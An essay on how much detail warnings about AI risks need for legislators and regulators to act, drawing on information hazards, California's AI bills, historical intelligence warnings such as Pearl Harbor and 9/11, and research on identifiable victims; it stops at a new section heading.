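# How much detail legislators and regulators need to act on warnings about AI

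## What counts as detail, and what counts as acting on a warning

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and advocacy groups have warned governments that artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, or could even lead to human extinction. Such warnings can vary in detail from a one-sentence statement that the danger is serious to a long briefing on how the harm would happen, what tests have found and what the government should do.

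Officials may agree with a vague warning and do nothing, because it gives them nothing specific to act on. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) partly blames the poor preparation for COVID-19 on the experts who had predicted a pandemic, because they had not told politicians how lethal or transmissible it would be. But an attacker can learn something useful from a precise warning, or find out about a weapon he had not considered.

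### The al-Qaeda memo

One documented case of the second danger is an e-mail of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book on biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worrying about how easy they were to make from ordinary materials. The next month the two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

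The e-mail came from a pair of computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in late 2001 for $1,100, although accounts sometimes give the impression that soldiers captured it. By his account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), a thief had taken the computers from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Most of the files were in Arabic, so the e-mail's English wording is probably a translation.

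Al-Zawahiri may have been wrong about his own organisation. George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The New York Review of Books printed trial testimony in which a former member, al-Fadl, dated a visit connected with chemical weapons to 1993 or early 1994. Nearly six weeks before the e-mail, Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported from Cairo that defendants in a military trial had confessed that bin Laden's followers already had germ weapons, ordered by post. That claim is hard to believe, because al-Qaeda's own scientist later failed to get hold of a dangerous strain of anthrax. The testimony and Tenet's account are stronger evidence against the view that Western alarm gave al-Qaeda the idea of unconventional weapons in general. The e-mail supports the narrower claim that a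 senior leader believed the alarm had directed him to biological weapons.

The alarm he had in mind may have been a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The link to Cohen is a conjecture, though someone reportedly found a photograph of him with the bag in Afghanistan. If it is right, the warning that did the damage was easy to picture and contained almost no information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an "attention hazard". An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and public worry about one of them shortens the search. This requires neither specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a "data hazard"), nor a general idea that a capable person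 can work out alone (an "idea hazard"). Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to hide a subject can have the same effect, since secrecy suggests there is something worth finding.

So keeping a warning vague does not make it safe, and it makes sense to ask which details the warning contains and what each one is for.

### Five kinds of detail

*Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, lists five things that an emergency alert to the public should contain: its source, the hazard and its impact, the location, the time, and guidance on what to do. Earlier research found that complete messages help people decide how to protect themselves, yet most wireless emergency alerts in the United States leave something out. The list needs changes before it fits a warning to a government about AI, because the recipient has to decide for other people, often about a harm with no location yet. The harm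 may also come from an attacker who could read the warning.

For warnings of this sort, five kinds of detail matter:

- pathway: how the harm would come about, meaning who would do what and with which tools;
- evidence: what somebody has measured or seen;
- timing and target: when the harm would come, and whom or what it would hit;
- remedy: what the official should do about it;
- method: instructions that an attacker could use.

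*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) explains that in intelligence work, a "tactical" warning gives a threat's timing and target, while a "strategic" warning reports only that an important threat is emerging.

A warning can have any of these without the others. Cohen gave a crude pathway and little else. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" as an example of what not to send. That alert is nearly all remedy, while the better version also locates the fire, recommends one road and rules out another that the fire has blocked. An informant who knows the date and the building but not the weapon can supply only timing and target. A laboratory that publishes an AI model's score on a virology exam supplies evidence but doesn't explain how anyone would come to harm. A scientist who publishes a pathogen's sequence for ordinary scientific reasons supplies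 method without giving a warning.

These categories overlap somewhat. A pathway becomes a method if the warner keeps adding detail, and the practical test is whether the next sentence would save an attacker work. Evidence can also help an attacker. For example, a table that ranks models by how much they help with dangerous biology is useful to a regulator, but also to an attacker choosing a model.

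An invented example shows what each kind adds. The trial in it never took place, and the figures and dates are made up. The bare version reads: "Advanced AI could cause a biological catastrophe." The warner then adds, in turn:

1. Pathway. "Someone with a little scientific training, and no experience of dangerous pathogens, could use an AI model as a tutor and get past mistakes that would otherwise have stopped them."
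2. Evidence. "In a trial this spring, 40 volunteers with that background attempted harmless laboratory tasks. Of the 20 who had the model, 11 finished. Of the 20 who had only a search engine, 4 did."
3. Timing and target. "Within about eighteen months anyone will be able to download a model this capable. We know of no group that is planning an attack. Large cities with international airports are the most exposed."
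4. Remedy. "Congress should make developers run trials like this before they release a model, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and their customers."

A legislator can do little with the bare sentence except agree or disagree. The pathway suggests which committee and agencies the problem belongs to. The evidence lets a sceptic question whether 40 people are enough, or whether harmless tasks resemble the real ones. That exposes the warner to criticism, but it also makes the claim worth arguing about. Only the date can expire. If two years pass and no such model is available for download, opponents will bring up the missed date every time the same person testifies. The remedy gives a drafter somewhere to start, and gives the companies that would pay for it a reason to object.

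The fifth addition would name a pathogen, list the steps and reproduce the questions that got useful answers out of the model. The example leaves this out because nobody needs it to hold a hearing or write a bill, and an official who doubts the trial can ask a reviewer with a security clearance to inspect the records. Lawmakers already legislate without such detail. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, identifies a pathway to harm and sets a threshold for it without describing a method. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the law covers models that could assist in creating biological weapons and defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

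### Who receives the warning

Legislators can hold hearings, take public positions, introduce bills and vote, but they cannot individually order a company to do anything. Much of what reaches them comes through staffers, who read the briefing first, judge whether it deserves the member's time, and draft the questions and often the bill text. A warning may go no further if a staffer cannot turn it into a question or a clause in a bill.

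Executive officials, such as presidents, governors, and agency heads, can move faster, but only within powers that legislators or a constitution have already given them. They can issue orders, restrict exports, and decide what the government buys and tests. Regulators write and enforce detailed rules under existing statutes, and they need evidence that will stand up in court.

These people may want different details from the same warning. In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent the catastrophic harms that many experts had warned about, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which a California State Assembly committee later quoted, he rejected any solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He had a pathway and a remedy, and he asked for evidence. A veto message is a public justification,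 so Newsom may have had other reasons.

### Six steps from attention to enforcement

"Acting on a warning" can mean anything from reading it to fining somebody. Six steps cover the range.

| Step | What an official does |
|---|---|
| Attention | Asks for a briefing, puts the subject on a hearing's agenda |
| Public stance | Gives a speech, signs a statement, votes for a non-binding resolution |
| Bill or draft rule | Introduces legislation or proposes a regulation |
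| Executive action | Issues an order, restricts exports, directs an agency |
| Binding law or rule | Enacts a statute or makes a regulation final |
| Enforcement | Inspects, investigates, imposes a penalty |

Officials do not always take the steps in this order. A president can issue an order before anyone has written a bill, and most bills fail. SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature but did not become law.

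SB 53 is a good reason to treat the last two steps separately. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way of reporting critical incidents, and creates civil penalties. But it contains no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group was campaigning for something stronger, but it is right about this gap.

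Scholars of intelligence use a more forgiving test. Ikani argues that a warning can succeed politically even if officials dismiss it, provided they took it seriously and dismissed it on its merits. Ikani also counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because the Biden administration accepted them, even though the invasion went ahead. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who studied warnings about war, also distinguish between getting officials' attention, changing their attitudes and moving them to act. The six steps track visible action, so they don't count a warning as a success if an official weighed it carefully and rightly rejected it. They also don't measure whether the action was wise. Meyer's *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* argues that over-reacting to a threat can hurt citizens as much as under-reacting.

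### Did the warning cause the policy?

Even when an official does act, it is hard to say that the warning was the reason, because other things happen at the same time, such as an election, an accident, a rival bill or an industry campaign. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Teles and Schmitt compared two American campaigns that looked much alike, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Both spent years and large sums and won over parts of business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but cap-and-trade never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt wrote that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

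Participants' own accounts of who influenced a policy are unreliable. Advocates tend to exaggerate their influence to please members and donors, and officials like to say that nobody influenced them. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, found that advocates can also understate their influence. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other had all the influence.

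The record is also incomplete. If a conversation was private, a researcher may find no trace of it and conclude that nothing happened, which Dür calls taking the absence of proof as proof of absence. A warning's only effect may also have been to stop a law from ending up weaker. In security matters, a warning that officials heed in time can look afterwards like a false alarm, and governments often keep their successes secret. The record of failures is biased too, because after a disaster people look for the warnings that officials ignored. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Christoph Meyer asks whether those warnings were as plentiful and as good as people later claim.

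Four kinds of evidence help, and SB 53 can serve as a test of each. The expert warning in this case is the final report of a working group on advanced AI models, which Newsom convened after the veto. The group published the report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

A legislator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, five months before the final report came out. The report therefore cannot explain why the bill existed, though it may have shaped later versions of it.

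Officials do credit the report. A California State Assembly committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) called the law "responsive" to them. Both statements deserve some weight, but a governor who has vetoed one bill and commissioned a report has good reason to present the next bill as the report's result. His office's announcement also gave another motive, the federal government's failure to legislate. The working group did not endorse any particular bill, as a press release on the California State Senate website acknowledges.

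Shared text is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used software to find passages that move from one bill into another. Their summary for general readers, *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (2015), begins with a seven-page bill on mortgage subsidies for service personnel that became the 900-page health care law of 2010. Tracking the bill's number alone would not show where the law's contents came from. Researchers can compare testimony or a report with a statute in the same way. The technique misses ideas that a drafter has reworded, and two documents may share a passage because both copied a third.

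The last sort of evidence comes from comparing cases in which the warning or the outcome differed. Meyer and colleagues compared four conflicts, three states and three international organisations. California allows a smaller comparison, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53. Between the two decisions, a report supplied the empirical analysis he had asked for, and SB 53 was also much narrower and required far less of companies. Either change could explain why he signed, and two bills are too few to separate their effects.

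## Why intelligence warnings go unheeded when they are general

Past intelligence warnings about attacks bear directly on whether governments respond better to more specific warnings. There are dozens of cases, a larger sample than two Californian bills, and historians can often establish what officials knew and when. But the cases are mostly military, and scholars chose many of them because they ended in disaster.

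### Strategic and tactical warning

Davis (2003), a CIA veteran, distinguishes tactical from strategic warnings by how specific they are. A tactical warning should identify the attacker, target, time and means of an attack so that somebody can stop it. A strategic warning rests on inference and should reach officials well before there is any sign of a particular attack, while they still have time to prepare.

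Davis compares the official to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come, but can still install lights, better locks and an alarm. He thinks governments can reduce surprise but never eliminate it, and he cites scholars who believe that a well-prepared government with no warning of an attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared one that has been warned. The drawback is that officials have to pay for precautions without knowing whether an attack will come, and others may object to the expense.

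Others define strategic and tactical warning differently. Cynthia Grabo, a long-serving American warning analyst, defined strategic warning as a judgement that an enemy had probably decided to use force, and left tactical warning to military commanders. A 2017 Pentagon handbook distinguished the two largely by the time remaining, from months or years for a strategic warning down to hours for a tactical one. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, would drop both terms, partly because agencies can use them to claim work or to avoid it. For example, an office that handles threats six months to two years away can treat one that is eight weeks away as another office's job. He is probably right about bureaucracies, but Davis's version is still the most useful for thinking about detail, because it distinguishes warnings by what they specify and does not require an enemy who has decided anything.

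### Pearl Harbor and Midway

In her 1962 book, the standard account of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had collected plenty of signals of the Japanese attack but could not pick them out from the "noise" of irrelevant and misleading reports. If she is right, the solution is better analysis. An official report, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, also blamed a lack of imagination.

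Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, disagrees. As START, a research consortium on terrorism, summarises his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the key to stopping an attack is to acquire precise, tactical intelligence and to have decision-makers who will listen to it. Better analysis and more imagination matter less. The sequence of warnings before Pearl Harbor allows a rough test of the two views:

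- From 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US fleet's annual exercises regularly included an air attack on Pearl Harbor.
- On 30 December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, wrote to the Navy's leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there.
- On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". It expected a Japanese move within days, against the Philippines, the Thai or Malay peninsula, or possibly Borneo.
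- Three days later the Japanese changed their radio call signs. Their carriers sailed in silence while stations on land sent false traffic, and the fleet's intelligence officer in Hawaii assumed that the carriers were still in home waters.
- At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December, less than an hour before the first bombs fell, Army radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty told them that these were American bombers and that they should disregard them.

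The early warnings gave the target and the pathway but no date. The war warning gave an approximate date and named places that Japan attacked on the same day as Pearl Harbor or about a week later, but it left out Hawaii. Nobody connected the date with Hawaii until the aircraft were on radar. This fits Dahl's account better than Wohlstetter's, although Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, thinks the two commanders in Hawaii had ample warning and were wrong to wait for certainty. She also reports that the Navy knew Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that they expect to leave within days, but did not tell the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii.

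Six months later the Americans did have the date and the place. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), codebreakers under Joseph Rochefort could read only a small part of the Japanese naval traffic, but they worked out that a coming operation was aimed at a place the Japanese called "AF", which was probably Midway. To check, the Americans had the base at Midway send an uncoded message that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon told their own forces that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet.

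Nimitz was also readier to listen than his predecessor, since Pearl Harbor had already happened and the country was at war. As with the two Californian bills, two things changed at once, here the detail of the warning and the commander's willingness to listen, and the comparison can't separate their effects. This doesn't refute Dahl, who holds that both are necessary, but it leaves open how much the extra detail contributed. His reviewers disagree about what he found. Herman Reinhold, reviewing *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, takes him to mean that the commanders at Pearl Harbor lacked tactical intelligence. A reviewer for Air University takes him to mean that information was available in both cases and that the decision-makers made the difference. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) puts more weight on individuals, and on one man's success in convincing Nimitz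 to trust his analysis.

Terrorism cases support Dahl's argument better. In 1993 the FBI broke up a plot to bomb landmarks in New York. It had an informant among the plotters, and officials were paying attention because terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center a few months earlier. But before the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in East Africa, officials understood that the attackers were hostile but had nothing specific to act on.

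Reinhold finds the argument convincing overall but complains that Dahl rushes through nine of his cases and looks at them only from the American side. He also asks what the United States could have done about the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, even if its leaders had believed every warning. This objection is serious because a precise warning is of little use to an official who has no way to respond.

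### September 11

The strategic warning before the attacks of 11 September 2001 was good. Davis concludes from the public record that intelligence agencies gave the warning and that officials received and believed it. In the months before the attacks, the agencies told officials clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely. Studies had begun to propose remedies, such as tougher screening of air passengers and closer cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement. But the government did not take measures that matched the scale of the threat.

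The best-known warning is the President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001, which the White House declassified in April 2004. CIA analysts titled the item "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" and wrote that he had wanted to attack the country since 1997 and had spoken of retaliating in Washington, and that al-Qaeda members had lived in or travelled to the United States for years. They reported suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, including recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. They also mentioned a call in May to an American embassy about a group planning an attack with explosives, and said the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden.

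The briefing gave no date or flight and named no one preparing the attack. It mentioned an uncorroborated 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of a prisoner. It did not raise the possibility that hijackers would fly aircraft into buildings, and it recommended nothing. Of the five kinds of detail, it included a fair amount of evidence, a vague pathway and target, and no date or remedy.

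One detail in the briefing, that 70 investigations were under way, may have done harm. Analysts offered the figure as evidence of danger, but it could also suggest that somebody was already dealing with it. President George W. Bush told the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, that he had thought the briefing was historical and had found the 70 investigations heartening. The Commission found that the number was generous, because it included inquiries into fund-raising and counted each individual separately.

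Other parts of the government had more specific clues. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested looking into bin Laden's followers at American flying schools. On 16 August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flying student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. By late August the CIA and the FBI knew that two al-Qaeda members, both future hijackers, had entered the country. After the attacks, critics said that the agencies had failed to "connect the dots", which restates Wohlstetter's argument. Together the clues would certainly have suggested a pathway, but it is less clear that they would have revealed a date or a target. Dahl argues that the government needed to collect more intelligence.

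But a lack of detail cannot explain everything, because officials could have toughened passenger screening without knowing the date of an attack. The Hoover Institution's *Truth to Power?* recounts that the 9/11 Commission described a conventional view that bin Laden was dangerous but posed no radically new threat. The Bush administration had also built its security policy around missile defence, which does not protect against terrorists. Davis describes what some observers call an "inconvenient warning". Officials accepted that the danger was real, but not firmly enough to pay for protection, inconvenience the public and take on the interest groups that would object.

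### The gap between warning and response

Scholars of conflict call this failure to act the warning-response gap. The usual reference is *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), which examines how governments can head off crises. Governments need early warning to do this, but early warning is not enough. An official who accepts a warning must then make a difficult decision, which gives him a motive to doubt the warning or ask for more information.

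Officials sometimes have good reasons for not acting on a warning. A writer for Responsible Statecraft (2020) points out that warners can usually describe only possibilities and perhaps probabilities, while officials face painful trade-offs. Henry Kissinger, the former national security adviser, reputedly told an analyst, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Proctor concludes from cases like this that warners must also persuade. This is awkward for intelligence analysts, who are supposed to stay out of policy. Davis suggests a compromise in which analysts set out the measures officials could take, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and leave the choice to them.

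The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that sudden attacks usually succeed because leaders hesitate, even when their intelligence services have warned them. In 1973, for example, Israeli planners expected 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack, enough to call up the reserves. Egypt had spent years holding exercises near the border so that the Israelis would get used to seeing troops there, and shortly before the attack it announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. Calling up Israel's reserves would have hurt the economy and might have pushed Egypt and Syria towards war. The government ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, and the attack came that afternoon.

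Grabo argues in *Strategic Warning* that the picture often becomes less clear while officials put off a decision, usually in the hope that it will become clearer. An army cannot hide the movement of troops and supplies that begins weeks or months ahead, but the final orders are hard to detect, and there may be a lull just before the attack. Dates are especially unreliable. In a study she cites of 162 operations with a set date, the attacker kept to the date in about 51 per cent of cases, was late in 44 per cent and early in 5 per cent, so a correct report of the original date would have looked wrong almost half the time.

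### When officials ignored specific warnings

If Dahl is right, policymakers should act on a specific warning as long as they are willing to hear it. Copple cites research by Borer, Burkett and Twining which found that American intelligence had given unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise these warnings because the warnings contradicted the policies they were pursuing.

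Korea's place on that list is doubtful, because the warnings were less clear at the time than they seem in hindsight. Grabo calls the North Korean invasion of June 1950 a real surprise. For at least a year, analysts had received about one report a month that the North would attack on a particular date, and they had no good reason to believe the June report more than the others. China's entry into the war that autumn is not a clear case either. The Chinese warned the Indian ambassador on 3 October that they would intervene, but later that month the American warning committee recorded that intervention was becoming less likely. The Korea Society (2021) describes an article in which Jonathan Corrado found that contradictory analysis had undercut the warnings.

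The Dutch experience in 1940 is stronger evidence. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for invading the Netherlands. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May, but by Grabo's account the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. They had an excellent source, a date and a target, but they no longer trusted Oster because so many of the precise dates he had given them had passed without an attack.

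In 2022 or earlier, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault from Gaza, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall. The plan described in unusual detail how the attack would work. Officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative" because they thought such an operation was beyond Hamas's abilities. Hamas attacked in October 2023. The extra detail had not persuaded officials, who lacked evidence that Hamas could carry out the plan.

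The same warning can also convince one government and fail to convince another. The Biden administration accepted the American intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine, but the French and German governments did not. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ikani attributes much of the two governments' disbelief to the false American claims about Iraqi weapons two decades earlier, and to the American government's surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021.

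Ikani sorts out cases like these by grading each warning separately on three things, from complete failure to full success: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether they considered it on its merits. At Pearl Harbor the analysis was incomplete and the communication poor. The right Dutch officials received accurate information but did not believe it. More detail directly improves only the analysis, and it can make the other two worse, since a long assessment takes time to write and a busy official may not finish it. But analysts who simplify their findings to persuade an official may lose accuracy.

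### When acting is worth the cost

An official can believe a warning completely and still be right to do nothing, if the available measures are expensive and would not help much. A simple rule makes this explicit. He should act when

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, e is the share of that loss that the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

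Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would cause $100 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $2 billion, and the proposed response costs $500 million. If an official knows only that some kind of attack may come, he might spread the money over many precautions and prevent 5 per cent of the loss. The expected benefit is then $100 million, which is less than the response costs, so it is rational to wait. If the warning also explains how the attack would work, he might find a measure that prevents half of the loss. The expected benefit then rises to $1 billion and he should act, even though the attack is no more likely than before.

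In this example, a measure breaks even if it prevents 25 per cent of the loss. The same rule shows how likely the harm must be for a given measure to be worth taking. A measure that prevents 5 per cent of the loss is worth taking only if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent, while for one that prevents 50 per cent the threshold is 1 per cent. Someone who only argues that the danger is more likely than officials think may therefore do better to look for a more effective remedy.

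Other details affect other parts of the sum. A known target can reduce C because the official can guard one building instead of a thousand, and a known date can reduce it because the official can guard for a week instead of a year. But false alarms add to C. If the Dutch had mobilised for all thirty of Hitler's dates, twenty-nine of the mobilisations would have been false alarms, though mobilising every time might still have been worth it. In some cases e is close to zero whatever the warning contains. In 1945 the Japanese army in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for seven months and correctly judged that they could attack at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of 8 August. The Japanese had already sent many of their best units elsewhere, and a more precise date would hardly have saved them.

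The rule depends on p, which nobody knows for an event that has never happened, and if L is large enough, almost any p seems to justify almost any expense. The rule also compares acting now with never acting, although an official can often pay a little to learn more. In the example, finding the better measure is worth $500 million after its cost, so a study with a one-in-ten chance of finding it would be worth up to $50 million. Finally, the rule considers one danger at a time. The Atlantic Council's *US policymakers knew a pandemic was coming* imagines an official replying that there are too many warnings about all sorts of things, and an official indeed cannot pay for everything that passes the test.

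### How far the comparison with AI goes

Officials who hear warnings about AI face the same difficulties as the officials in these cases. They have other worries, the burdens of acting come before the benefits, and someone with a stake in the matter will tell them the danger is imaginary. The 2023 Senate testimony on AI and biological attacks was a strategic warning in Davis's sense, while the cyber incidents of 2026 came closer to tactical warning.

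The comparison is weaker when nobody intends harm. The precise intelligence Dahl describes usually comes from an informant or an intercepted message, and both depend on someone having a plan. A terrorist who wants to use an AI model may have one, but there is no plan behind an accident or an AI system that behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Such dangers can exist for years without a set date that a warning could include. Analysts traditionally define a threat as a capability combined with an intention, and Proctor notes that this definition fits badly when a complex system causes harm unintentionally.

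Pandemics are the closest case. In 2013 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, warned of a new respiratory disease that would spread easily and kill or incapacitate more than one per cent of its victims. His warning was fairly specific about the harm but included no remedy. Dahl, writing in Just Security about similar warnings from Clapper's successor, asked where policymakers would have started even if they had wanted to act. He concluded that agencies must produce specific warnings about the actual threat as it arises.

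For a virus, that means detecting the first cases quickly. This is good advice, but it undervalues what officials can do beforehand. A government can stockpile masks without knowing which virus is coming, just as Davis's homeowner can buy a lock without knowing who the burglar will be. Similarly, a government could require tests of AI models and secure the most dangerous ones before anyone can say what the first accident will be.

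The other difference is who holds the evidence. An intelligence analyst works for the government and tries to find out what a foreign power is hiding. With AI, much of the best evidence about what a new model can do belongs to the company that built it, which decides what to test and, unless a law requires otherwise, what to tell officials. The company may be giving the warning, or it may be the one that would pay for the response, or both. The official's position is easier than Nimitz's in one respect, because the official can ask legislators for the power to inspect the company's records, and can have his own experts repeat a test while a sceptic watches.

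## What vivid and concrete messages do to public concern

In the intelligence cases, the detail of a warning and the reader's willingness to believe it often changed together. Experiments can separate the two by randomly assigning which version of a message each participant reads. But the participants are mostly members of the public, and much of the older research asks them to donate to charity, which is very different from passing a law.

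Advice to make a warning "concrete" can refer to its vividness, its closeness or the amount of information it contains. Vividness is how easily readers can picture the harm. Closeness is how near the harm comes to their own lives, for example to their town, job or children. Cohen's bag of sugar was vivid but contained almost no information, while a table of test scores contains a lot of information but gives readers little to picture. A letter telling a man that his pension fund has lost money is close but not vivid.

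Researchers also measure different reactions. Someone can become more worried about AI without supporting any particular law, or support a law without signing a petition for it.

### The identifiable victim effect

Jessica McClure, a toddler in Texas, fell down a well towards the end of 1987, and rescuers needed 58 hours to get her out. Americans sent her family more than $700,000, although similar sums spent on preventive health care could have saved far more children. People respond more strongly to one known person than to a statistic about many, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

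Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, separately tested four possible causes of people's greater willingness to help an identified victim than statistical ones. The first is vividness, since we usually know more about an identified victim. The second is certainty, because she will die without help, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. The third is that she is the whole group at risk, so saving her saves all of it. The fourth is that her accident has already happened, while those of statistical victims have not.

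Two studies did not support the popular view that vivid details about a victim increase people's concern. In the first, participants read about a road accident in which either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to see her parents needed a helicopter rescue. Of 85 people who rated both versions, 64 thought them equally important, 13 favoured the anonymous victim and 8 favoured the secretary. In the second study, at Pittsburgh airport, 121 travellers read about someone trapped in a collapsed car park after an earthquake. Giving him a name, a family and a photograph did not reliably increase their support for closing a nearby motorway to protect him.

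The share of the group saved did matter. In the first study, 44 of 86 people gave a higher rating to a programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at one road junction than to one that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on all American roads. Only 13 rated the national programme higher. The second study found the same pattern, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that the size of the group is often a matter of framing, since anyone describing a danger can choose whether to present the victims as a share of those at one junction or in the whole country.

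A later experiment removed the victim's story. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, let people who had kept a sum of money share it with others who had lost theirs. The givers knew the recipients only by number, and they gave more if the recipient's number had already been drawn than if the draw was about to happen. The researchers then asked for donations to build a house for a poor family, telling donors nothing else about the family. People gave more when told that the charity had already selected the family than when told that it would.

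The best-known experiments are by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to fight hunger in Africa. One version described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Another gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first study, of 121 people, readers of Rokia's story donated an average of $2.83, and readers of the figures donated $1.17.

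The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance by having some participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more to individuals than to statistics. These participants gave Rokia only $1.36, and they gave the statistical victims no more than before. In another study, with 159 people, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 per person, but the same story followed by the statistics raised $1.43. Adding true and relevant facts thus reduced giving by 40 per cent. The researchers suggest that thinking analytically weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for the many, although readers may also have felt that their money was too little to make a difference.

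### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The effect now looks much smaller than those donations suggest, and it may not exist in the general form that charities and journalists adopted. A meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed those studies, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also tried to repeat the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that attempt as a failure, with the type of victim explaining none of the variation in giving and an upper limit of 0.3 per cent.

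Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, note that the original study's two letters differed in several ways besides the number of victims, which may help explain its large effect. Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story, concerned a child and explained how a donation would help her. The other listed facts about whole populations, with no picture and no account of what the money would do. The comparison therefore could not separate the effect of vividness from that of information, and only one group of readers was offered a remedy.

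Hart and colleagues removed most of these differences. In their second experiment, 1,085 Americans read texts that differed only in whether they referred to Rokia or to girls across Kenya, accompanied by a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Neither the text nor the picture changed people's feelings, the amount they said they would donate, or their support for government aid. An earlier experiment with 924 people compared one woman, five women and statistics about millions, and also found no difference. These results rule out a large effect but not a tiny one, because an experiment needs roughly 3,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05.

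*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants in total. Identifying a victim made people feel more, but they did not offer more money. In one study, people offered less after reading a letter from the parents of a child with cancer than after reading a plain description of the hospital's work. All the donations were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real money.

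Some evidence still points the other way. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totaling 13,259 people, reported that people help less as the number of victims grows. But it examined the number of victims, not whether the reader knows who they are, and any meta-analysis can inherit the bias of the journals it draws on. It would be unwise for someone drafting a warning to rely on one sympathetic victim to persuade readers.

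### When one person's story lowers support for a policy

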